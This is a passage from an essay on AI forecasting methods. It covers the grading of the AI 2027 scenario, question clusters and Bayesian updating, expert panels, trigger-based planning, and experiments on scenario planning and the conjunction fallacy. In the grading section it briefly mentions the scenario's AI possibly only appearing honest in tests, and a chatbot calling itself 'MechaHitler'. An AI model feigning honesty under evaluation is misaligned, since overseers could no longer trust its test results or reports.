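| 5 per cent less | 40 months | 64 months |
| 10 per cent less | 33 months | 44 months |

In the bottom row, the forecaster could be wrong by a factor of a thousand about how far AI has to go, and the date would move by only 11 months. The choice of row has a larger effect on the longer forecast. It's hard to tell from past progress which row is right, because the three curves look very similar at first.

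Lifland accepts some of the technical criticisms, and the team changed the model in response. He also credits Peter Johnson with pointing out problems earlier. But he thinks titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work in general, and he rejects nearly all the arguments against doing it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead acknowledged that people disagree strongly about the speeding-up assumption and that it can lead to vastly different forecasts. They now give more weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

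Titotal could find these faults because the authors had published their equations. A statement like "governments struggle to keep up" could not have been checked in this way. This is an argument for publishing a model, though, not for writing a story. Someone can read the whole narrative closely without learning that its date depends on the shape of a curve.

Other critics think the research makes the fiction seem more credible than it should. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called AI 2027 a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a sympathetic column, also described it as essentially science fiction backed by rigorous research.

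How the authors worked partly supports the complaint. They finished the forecasts of computing power early and put them into the story. But the models of when AI would automate programming, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later. Moving the story by a year would have meant so much rewriting that they made few changes, and Lifland says that these models mainly explained the team's reasoning. The dates for an AI that surpasses the best programmers did not match:

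| | Date |
|---|---|
| In the story | March 2027 |
| Output of the timelines model | December 2028 |
| Lifland's own median | 2030 |

Lifland put his own estimate later than the model's because he suspected the model had undiscovered mistakes, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. This was good judgement, and the authors published the research for anyone to check. But a reader who sees a story with a technical appendix will naturally assume that the story's date came from the appendix.

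### What readers made of "2027"

Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. In April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* said there was one year to go "until that prophesied AGI moment". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) On the project's blog, a sceptical reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone that they had a year left, "maybe two". The reply, evidently from Kokotajlo, said that the team had never claimed to know the date and that its members had published probabilities spread over several years. His own median had been 2028 and Lifland's, as he remembered it, 2030 or 2032.

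The authors chose 2027 as the most likely single year, which can easily be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with the remaining 43 per cent spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year, and the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 per cent.

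The authors added a note to the website in November 2025 explaining this, seven months after the scenario came out. By then JD Vance, the American vice-president, had apparently referred to it in an interview about the AI race with China, which is relevant to the worry that forecasts of a race could help bring one about. The misreading was partly the team's fault. At publication, Kokotajlo had told a newspaper columnist, "We predict" AI that is better than people at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Lifland agrees that the scenario's name drew more attention to the date than the team expected. He thinks it also led many people to take the possibility of rapid progress more seriously, which was part of the aim.

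A probability attached to a date can evidently be ambiguous too, even when a team that dislikes vagueness writes it. It was unclear whether the numerical forecasts described when AI would actually reach a given level, or when it would do so if nobody slowed it down. The supplements implied the first, but some of the authors had been assuming the second, and they settled on the second in August 2026.

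The authors had hoped that people would contradict the scenario, and planned to pay prizes for the best alternatives. Lifland was disappointed by the ones they received. One critic published *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) so that he could not claim credit later without having taken a risk. He predicted that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary" would have happened and that AI would not be "meaningfully self-improving". He was right to give a deadline, but "particularly" and "meaningfully" both have borderline cases, so the two sides may well disagree about who was right.

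### Grading the story

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measures with numbers was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. It judges most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. These are the authors' own grades, and they vary a good deal in how much judgement they required:

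| In the story | What happened | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Yes |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion | Yes |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October | Yes |
| OpenBrain's rivals are 3–9 months behind | A lead of 0–2 months | Partly: companies lead in different areas |
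| AI speeds up research by a stated factor | Slower than expected | Poorly: the definition is clear but the data are not |
| Developers "frequently" update their models | The authors count this as correct | No: nobody said how often "frequently" is |
| No more incidents as extreme as in 2023–2024 | Unclear | Only in clear cases |

The last row became hard to grade in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The authors had excluded incidents that a user deliberately prompted. Users and the chatbot both contributed to this one, so it is a borderline case, and more facts about it might not settle the grade.

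Measuring how much AI speeds up research has proved just as hard, although the authors had defined it exactly, so removing all the vagueness from a claim does not guarantee that anyone can check it. One trial by METR, which measures what AI can do, found that tools from early 2025 made programmers slower. A later METR study found that people worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, probably an underestimate, while staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated a factor of about four. Kokotajlo settled on a factor of two. The authors also decided that they had set the starting value too high. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that this revision was the main reason for a very low score of 17 per cent on the measure.

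The overall figure of 65 per cent depends on the averaging method. Predictions were first averaged within each category, because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent.

They then used the result to revise their forecast. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that speed, the same progress would happen between about 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

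In August the authors raised their estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo put his own at about 75. But they also dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one that had gone badly, and treated the speed-up of research differently, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from faster progress.

Their forecasts had already moved in the same direction for other reasons. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that fully automates coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August grading is the latest on the project's blog.

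Progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed may not be a bad result compared with other forecasts. Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and AI experts mostly expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. However, he used different measures, so this doesn't show that AI 2027 was more accurate.

A single speed also hides errors that aren't about timing. The August review calls the early 2026 chapter very accurate, but the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. As far as the authors could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, though they thought the story's gap of about six months between the best Chinese and American models was roughly right. Nationalisation is a political decision, so it makes little sense to say that China has taken it at 75 per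 cent of the expected speed. If the government never takes it, events have diverged from the story, and changing the dates won't correct that.

The largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey the authors had chosen showed no increase, but they suspect that concern has grown and that they picked a poor measure. They may be right. Anyone who writes a precise test years in advance risks picking a poor measure, but a forecaster who changes the test after seeing the result loses much of the benefit of having set one.

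Some of the story's most important claims are about whether AI has the goals its developers intended, and these have hardly been graded. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong noted that researchers can check revenue and test scores, but can't grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. In the scenario, OpenBrain's own safety team also can't tell whether the AI is honest or has only learned to appear honest in tests, and the two endings depend largely on the answer.

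## The case for joining loose scenarios to precise questions

AI 2027 had to work as both a story and a forecast. Some researchers would split these into two stages. A group first writes loose scenarios to widen its view of what could happen. It then writes precise questions about the next year or two and uses the answers to judge which scenario the world is moving towards. If this works, Shell's planners and Tetlock's forecasters need not have been rivals, since their methods suit different stages.

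### Question clusters

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) put this idea to American policymakers. They think scenarios give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasts show too little of it. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill two Americans by December. But a president wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over the next few decades, and nobody can define "threaten" or "interests" precisely enough to score an answer.

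Their example starts from four scenarios for China in 2050 that RAND had published that summer, called Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding China. A planner who takes all four seriously has to prepare for almost anything. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore suggest a "cluster" of questions for each scenario. The cluster for Triumphant China might include:

- On 31 December 2020, will China control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds?
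- Will China's economy grow by more than ten per cent in 2023?
- When will China's international television network have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America?

Each question has to pass the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. The questions in a cluster should also help to tell the scenarios apart and cover different subjects, so that no single surprise determines the conclusion. If the forecasts for most of the questions move in the same direction, the planner has a reason to reconsider the strategy.

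American intelligence analysts had done something similar since the early 1960s by listing actions, such as large troop movements, that might come before a Soviet attack. Scoblic and Tetlock see two weaknesses in such lists. People who have imagined a scenario tend to find signs of it, and they are poor at recognising which events will matter. Exact wording helps with the first problem, because nobody can decide afterwards that a modest exercise was a "large" movement. Forecasts also give earlier warning than a list, since the probability of an event can rise months before it happens.

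A precisely worded question isn't necessarily useful. China's network could overtake Voice of America in Africa because Congress had cut the American broadcaster's budget, which would be very weak evidence that China was triumphant. Scoblic and Tetlock also had no trial in which planners with question clusters did better than planners without them, and the tournament results support only the forecasting half of their proposal.

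### A cluster for the ministry

Suppose the science ministry wants to know which of two scenarios the world is heading for. In the scenario from the example sentence, AI does much of the work of AI research and governments struggle to keep up. In the opposite corner of the grid, AI remains a familiar technology under steady supervision. In October 2026 an official drafts four questions. Each of the last two columns gives the chance of a "yes" if the world is heading for that column's scenario. All the figures are invented.

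| Question | What settles it | Struggling governments | Steady supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before 2028, will Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI publish a figure of at least 50% for the share of its AI research that AI does, measured in the hours people would have needed? | The companies' publications | 50% | 10% |
| 2. In the ministry's 2027 survey of university AI groups, will the median group give a figure of at least 50% on the same measure? | The survey | 60% | 15% |
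| 3. Before 1 July 2028, will parliament pass a law that makes AI companies report accidents to a regulator within 72 hours? | The official record | 30% | 65% |
| 4. On 1 July 2028, will people be working in at least 90% of the regulator's technical posts? | The regulator's staff list | 30% | 60% |

Bayes' rule gives the effect of an answer on the odds between two scenarios:

new odds = old odds × (chance of that answer in the first scenario ÷ chance of it in the second)

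The ministry earlier gave the example sentence a 20 per cent chance and each of the other three stories 10 per cent, so the odds of the first scenario (the example sentence) against the second start at 2 to 1. If parliament has not passed the law by July 2028, the official compares the chance of a "no" in each scenario, which is 70 per cent in the first and 35 per cent in the second. The new odds are 2 × (70 ÷ 35) = 4, or 4 to 1. If parliament does pass the law, they are 2 × (30 ÷ 65) ≈ 0.9, or roughly even. Considering only these two scenarios, the chance of the example sentence rises from 67 to 80 per cent without the law and falls to 48 per cent with it.

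The ministry can learn something before 2028. Its figures imply a chance of about 42 per cent that the law will pass, if one of the two scenarios is coming. If a group of forecasters lowers that to 25 per cent after an election, the example sentence has a chance of 0.25 × 48 + 0.75 × 80 = 72 per cent. This is a smaller change than the answer in 2028 would bring, but it comes while the ministry can still do something about the law.

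The rule also shows which questions are worth asking. "Will any AI company release a new model in 2027?" is easy to forecast, but a "yes" is almost certain in both scenarios, so it would barely change the odds. If the answers to questions 1 and 2 were independent evidence, a "yes" to each would multiply the odds by 5 and then by 4, taking them from 2 to 1 up to 40 to 1. But companies and universities may well use the same AI tools, in which case the second "yes" would add little to the first. The ministry also needs questions 3 and 4, because questions 1 and 2 don't help to separate the example sentence from the story in which research is just as fast and the rules keep pace.

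### Where the percentages come from

The questions are precise, but the link between each question and its story is as loose as the story. The example sentence is about the early 2030s and doesn't mention what parliament does in 2028, so somebody had to judge that the law would have a 30 per cent chance in that world. Another official might say 60, because struggling governments often pass laws in a hurry and then fail to enforce them. With her figure, a "no" multiplies the odds by only 40 ÷ 35, or about 1.14.

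Nobody will soon be able to score the link between 2028 and 2035. Scoblic and Tetlock accept that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing three to five years ahead, which is why they want short-term questions. But to use a short-term answer as evidence about 2035, the ministry still needs a view of how 2028 leads to 2035. If it writes that view down first, the two officials find out that they disagree before the answer arrives, and neither can claim in July 2028 to have expected it all along.

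A more serious problem is that the ministry gave 70 per cent to futures outside this pair: 20 per cent to the other two stories and 50 to futures that it had not described. Suppose the law has an 80 per cent chance of failing across all of those, perhaps because parliament is usually busy with something else. The overall chance of a "no" is then

0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 35 + 0.7 × 80 = 73.5 per cent

The example sentence contributes 14 of the 73.5 points, so its probability after a "no" is about 19 per cent. It is now four times as probable as its rival but slightly less probable than before. An official who considered only the two scenarios would have reported that its probability rose from 67 to 80 per cent.

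The ministry has little basis for the probability it gives to undescribed futures, as with any catch-all, and it would probably do better to treat surprises as a sign that its list is too short. If several answers would have been unlikely in all four stories, it should write a fifth. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, include this kind of revision in a procedure that RAND developed with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Analysts break scenarios down into drivers and then observable signals, turn the signals into questions, and return to the scenarios when an answer contradicts an important assumption.

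Computers can produce longer lists, though not complete ones. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that finds every outcome its rules allow within a set number of events, without ranking any by likelihood. Starting from the situation of six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, it produced eight scenarios, including one ending in each of the three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, it found the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. The program can combine only the kinds of event that somebody has described to it. Its designers also wrote those descriptions after the wars and the blockage, with hindsight that workshops don't have.

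### Asking experts to choose a scenario

A simpler way to join scenarios to numbers is to show experts several descriptions of the future and ask how likely each one is. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduce as a remedy for bold claims about AI that nobody can check. The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, who answer a survey each month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of these ask for a quantity, such as the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030, but one in the first survey offered three descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of that year:

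- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student, do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI works as an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere that people can.
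- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days and write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

The average expert gave 23 per cent to rapid progress and 28 per cent to slow, which leaves 49 for moderate. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario. But the experts had forecast vote shares, meaning the percentage of LEAP panellists who would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as "best matching the general level of AI progress". Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a forecast that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

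The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent if it doesn't. She should then predict a share of 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 per cent. These figures are slightly adapted from *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* by titotal, the blogger who also criticised the model behind AI 2027. The institute corrected its wording within a month, and now reports that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid". But titotal doubts that a correction can fix the result, since nobody knows which question the panellists thought they were answering. One superforecaster on the panel has admitted that he misread the question.

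The institute had a good reason for the odd wording. It wants to score its experts, but in 2030 no official record will show whether progress was slow, moderate or rapid, so it made the panel the judge. This gives the question a definite answer, but the panellists may not be able to agree. Bouchard thought the slow scenario was so advanced that it came close to AGI, while one of the survey's authors replied that others thought it had already happened. They were disagreeing about 2025, when anyone could try the systems. A split vote in 2030 may therefore reveal more about how panellists read the descriptions than about AI.

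Bouchard also objected that the survey had no scenario slower than "slow", so an expert who expected AI to stagnate had to choose the same description as one who expected steady improvement. The survey's author answered that adding scenarios would have lengthened the survey and made the answers worse. This is a fair defence of the survey as a whole, because other LEAP questions allow for very little progress, but it doesn't help readers interpret the 28 per cent.

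titotal would ask people for their own probability first, and then ask separately how the panel will vote, so that researchers could score the second answer. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios and did ask for people's own probabilities. The average economist gave 61 per cent to moderate or rapid progress combined. They also asked what would happen to the American economy in each scenario. If progress is rapid, the economists expected annual growth of 3.5 per cent and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050.

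Karger and colleagues used conditional forecasts to separate two disagreements that people usually treat as one. Experts differed over the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. Neither a growth forecast alone nor a set of scenarios without numbers could have shown this. It is probably the best evidence that combining scenarios with precise questions is useful, although it concerns why experts disagree and not whether any of them are right.

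Forecasters get feedback much sooner on LEAP's most precise questions. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert forecast as 3.4 hours, when the latest figure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts who had expected roughly that much progress in eight months learned within three weeks that they had probably expected too little. In the same survey, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, if it comes this century, and a majority vote of the panel decides that question. The ministry could put the software question in a cluster, but it would still have to decide how much the result counts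 as evidence for the rest of the "rapid" description.

### Triggers for changing a plan

Planners can also link scenarios to observations without calculating odds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND publication, advises governments to use AGI forecasts to structure their scenarios and not to plan around a single date. Military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want officials to prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way, and to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible and consequential but have had little preparation.

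They then recommend setting triggers, which are observable events after which planners must reconsider. Two of their examples are an AI system that completes weeks-long software projects on its own and AI that substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind the slower scenarios. Different policies need different evidence, so a labour ministry might wait for signs of job losses, while security officials should respond to what AI can do.

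A trigger is easier to use than Bayes' rule because nobody has to estimate the chance of an event in each scenario. It can also commit people to act while they still disagree about the odds. But the ministry has to accept a partly arbitrary threshold, and the one at 50 per cent is also vague, because "substantially" has borderline cases. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research AI does, and Sarma and colleagues warn that the companies may be reluctant to share the figures. The ministry could therefore pass its trigger without knowing, and might be safer with a cruder measure that it can observe itself.

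Sarma and colleagues also think that officials ignore forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20 per cent chance of something whether their own choices would change it. They recommend conditional questions. The ministry might ask how likely the regulator is to fill its posts by July 2028 if salaries rise by a third, and how likely if they don't. The answers would be much closer to what a minister needs to know, but only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because only one of the conditions will be met.

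Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did most of the drafting of their publication, while researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The researchers found invented citations and outdated facts in the drafts, and every co-author then checked every reference. Readers can judge the advice about triggers by the reasons given for it, whoever drafted them. But the advice synthesizes other people's work, and nobody has yet tested whether governments with triggers respond better than those without them.

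### When the questions take over

Once a cluster exists, people may focus on the questions and forget the story. Parliament could pass the 72-hour law without giving anyone the money to read the reports. The regulator could fill 90 per cent of its posts by lowering its standards, and would have a reason to if the minister were watching that number. In both cases the cluster would point to steady supervision even though governments were struggling.

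Some important, precise questions can't be answered in time. For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology began with worst-case scenarios for the United States and China, worked back to the trends that could produce them, and wrote questions with Metaculus. One question is whether either country will have put a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, according to information that is public by 2038. The ten-year wait is sensible because governments keep such things secret, but it means the answer can't serve as a warning.

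Starting with precise questions can also narrow a discussion too early. None of the ministry's four questions covers the defence official's worry about state-owned systems, perhaps because such systems are secret and no public source would settle the answer. If the group had started by writing questions, his concern might never have come up. This is a reason to write the stories first, as Scoblic and Tetlock and the RAND procedure all recommend, and to keep a list of the parts that no question covers.

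A percentage also doesn't show how few people produced it. When Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute wrote four AI scenarios for 2030 and held a workshop to forecast questions about AI, an average of only five or six people answered each question. The organisers warned that the results were not authoritative, but a minister's briefing can easily repeat such numbers without the warning.

Scoblic and Tetlock expected the greatest obstacle to be organisational. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), published in the same month as their essay, described Foretell, a Georgetown University project that linked crowd forecasts to scenarios for policymakers. The project later moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, and several thousand people contributed forecasts. RAND has since closed it and kept only an archive, though the closure doesn't show that the method failed.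 A ministry using this method with a horizon of 2035 would have to keep somebody writing, forecasting and scoring new questions for another nine years.

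## What experiments show about detail, likelihood and judgement

Nine years of scenarios and questions would be expensive, so the ministry might first ask whether anyone has tested these methods. Psychologists and management researchers have tested parts of them since the early 1980s. In some experiments they examined whether a detailed story makes readers overestimate how likely a future is, and in others whether doing scenario work improves people's judgement.

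### Ten likely steps

The conjunction rule holds because a second event can at best be certain once the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

If an official writes a ten-step story and thinks each step is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. This calculation does not require the steps to be independent, because each 80 per cent already takes the earlier steps into account.

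She can make the story more likely by broadening it. "In March 2028 parliament passes a law that makes AI companies report accidents within 72 hours" could become "parliament passes some law on AI before 2030". If she broadens all ten steps until each is 95 per cent likely, the chance of the whole story rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

The broad story is more likely because more futures fit it, and it is less informative for the same reason. If the minister learned that the detailed story was true, she could rule out futures with a combined probability of 89 per cent. Learning that the broad story was true would let her rule out only 40 per cent. Knowing that parliament will pass some law on AI doesn't help her decide how many inspectors to hire. A common measure of the information in a statement of probability p is −log₂ p, which gives 3.2 bits for the detailed story and 0.7 for the broad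 one.

The low figure for the detailed story applies to the whole sequence, and the ending can be much more likely. If the story ends with governments falling behind, hundreds of other sequences might lead there too, so the ending could have a 50 per cent chance even though this route to it has an 11 per cent chance. Somebody who dismisses the ending of AI 2027 by multiplying the probabilities of its steps has overlooked the other routes. Experimenters have mostly studied the opposite mistake, in which readers think an ending more likely because the steps towards it are convincing.

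### When the longer story seems likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone, but the forecasters' average estimate for the combination was more than three times as high.

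Tversky and Kahneman published the results in 1983, with similar ones for other questions. The averages below are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers:

| Who answered | Shorter version | Estimate | Longer version | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The powers suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and the powers suspend relations | 0.47% |
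| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |

Each person saw only one version, so no single forecaster broke the conjunction rule. Reading about Poland may have shown forecasters a route to a diplomatic break that the others had not considered. If the route was realistic, they were right to give a higher estimate, and the other group's mistake was failing to imagine it. Shell's planners would have recognised this as a reason to write scenarios. But it can't be the full explanation, because people also make the error when they see both versions. In another study, 147 students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart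 attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second percentage, although every man it counts is also counted in the first.

Tversky and Kahneman checked whether those students had misread the second question as asking how common heart attacks are among men over 55. They put that question to other students, whose average answer was 59 per cent. The students who had made the error had averaged 45 per cent, so they had not simply answered that question instead, though it may have raised their estimates.

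Small changes to the wording helped a great deal. The share of students who made the error fell as follows:

- With the original wording, 65 per cent made it.
- When students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, 31 per cent did.
- When the questions asked "how many of the 100 participants" and not what percentage, 25 per cent did.
- With both changes, 11 per cent did.

A scenario team could use this method by asking readers to imagine 100 futures, then say how many contain the ending and how many contain both the ending and the route described. This precaution would take little effort, although a story with ten steps may be harder to think about this way than a survey of heart attacks.

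The additions that raised the estimates were causes, so detail in general does not seem to mislead people. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive makes a crime seem more likely when it explains the crime, is fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted. They suspected that the oil question had a smaller effect because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already thinks of high prices. A date or the name of a city explains nothing, so these experiments give little reason to expect it to raise estimates.

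A loose scenario can therefore mislead in the same way as a precise one. Suppose the official adds to the example sentence that governments struggle "because their best engineers have left for the AI companies". The sentence is now less likely to be true but probably more convincing, and its terms are no more exact. Writers in the intuitive logics tradition arrange events by cause and effect, so their stories contain the kind of detail that raised estimates in Istanbul.

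Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set limits on its probability. But they objected to using them as the main way to estimate a probability, partly because it is easier to tell a story about a plan that works than about one that fails. A plan with ten steps that are each 95 per cent likely to succeed has a 40 per cent chance of failing, but each of the ten ways it could fail looks too unlikely to write about.

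### Too many believable futures

Writing several stories may not help the ministry correct for one persuasive story. Tetlock tested a similar approach in exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book about two decades of research on experts' forecasts. He asked experts to break broad possibilities, such as Canada holding together or breaking up, into more specific scenarios and to judge how likely each one was. The experts found something believable in many of the scenarios, and the probabilities they assigned rose to a total of more than 100 per cent.

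Some invented figures show how this could affect the ministry. An adviser gives a 40 per cent chance that AI will do at least half of all AI research by 2035, and a 60 per cent chance that it will do less. He then considers three ways in which AI could reach half and gives them 20, 20 and 15 per cent, which makes 55. If he also considers three ways in which it could fall short, he might give them 30, 25 and 20 per cent, which makes 75. The total is now 130 per cent. When he scales this back to 100, the chance that AI reaches half is 55 ÷ 130, or 42 per cent, which is close to his original 40. But if the group writes three stories about rapid progress and none about slow progress, he still gives 60 per cent to AI falling short. The chance that it reaches half is then 55 ÷ 115, or 48 per cent, so the group's choice of stories has raised his estimate by eight points.

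The exercises most affected the experts whom Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily doubt their own. He contrasts them with hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea. Foxes generally forecast better. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte describes hedgehogs as rigid and prone to predict too much change. Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised foxes, they revised their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs.

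The same openness seems to have made foxes easier to sway with scenarios. A hedgehog can dismiss a scenario that doesn't fit his theory, while a fox tends to see some merit in it. This is a problem for workshop organisers, because the open-minded experts they most want to invite may leave overestimating the likelihood of too many scenarios.

The inflated totals matter less to a group that, like Shackle, asks only what could happen. They become a problem when the group divides a budget according to how believable each story felt.

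### Does scenario work reduce overconfidence?

Consultants and scholars claim that scenario planning also improves the judgement of the people who do it. The literature review *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* collects claims that the method helps people learn, challenges their assumptions and protects them from cognitive biases. Companies have used scenario planning for half a century, but researchers have rarely tested these claims. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three experiments on managerial judgement in the literature, all with students, so they ran three studies of their own with working experts.

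Two of the student experiments measured confidence, one by the management scholar Paul Schoemaker (1993) and the other by Kuhn and Sniezek (1996). They reached opposite conclusions, and Phadnis and colleagues later reached a third:

| Study | Who made the judgements | Was there a control group? | Confidence after using scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students, about matters such as profit margins and market share | No | Lower: they gave wider ranges |
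| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology undergraduates, about matters such as the murder rate in Chicago over five decades | Yes | Higher |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts, about investments for the next thirty years | No | No overall change |

Kuhn and Sniezek's study had a control group that saw no scenarios, and in that respect its result is the most secure. Schoemaker's students might have widened their ranges only because they were answering for a second time. The students in the two studies also differed in how well they knew the subject. Schoemaker's students chose strategic issues that concerned them, while probably few of Kuhn and Sniezek's psychology undergraduates had firm views about the murder rate fifty years ahead. The effect of a scenario may therefore depend on whether people already have an opinion for it to unsettle, or form their opinion from the scenario itself.

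Even a clear fall in confidence would not show that judgement had improved. If someone gives ranges that she believes are 90 per cent likely to contain the truth, nine in ten of them should contain it. If only half of her original ranges would have done so, widening them is an improvement, but if all of them would have, widening them only makes them less informative. The forecasts in the last two studies in the table ran for thirty or fifty years, so nobody could check the answers. Those studies therefore measured how confident people felt, without testing whether that confidence was justified.

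A numerical exercise addresses overconfidence more directly. Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the full range of possible answers into intervals and asked people how likely each interval was to contain the true one. The ministry's adviser, for example, would give a probability to AI doing 0–20 per cent of AI research, then 20–40, and so on up to 100. In three experiments, this made people less likely to give ranges that were too narrow. Some of the benefit carried over when they later gave an ordinary 90 per cent range. Like a scenario workshop, the exercise makes people consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore, but it uses no stories. However, Hu and Simmons (2023) argue in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* that earlier research of this kind has confounds that make its results hard to interpret.

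The third student experiment looked at framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same facts are described in another way. A manager might approve a project when told it has a 70 per cent chance of success, but reject the same project when told it has a 30 per cent chance of failure. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also had a more positive effect on the quality of their decisions than traditional planning tools did.

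Comparing scenarios with another method is better than comparing them with nothing, since almost any structured exercise might help a little. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated their own decisions. People who enjoyed an unusual exercise may well think it helped them decide better. The finding about framing is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the students rated themselves.

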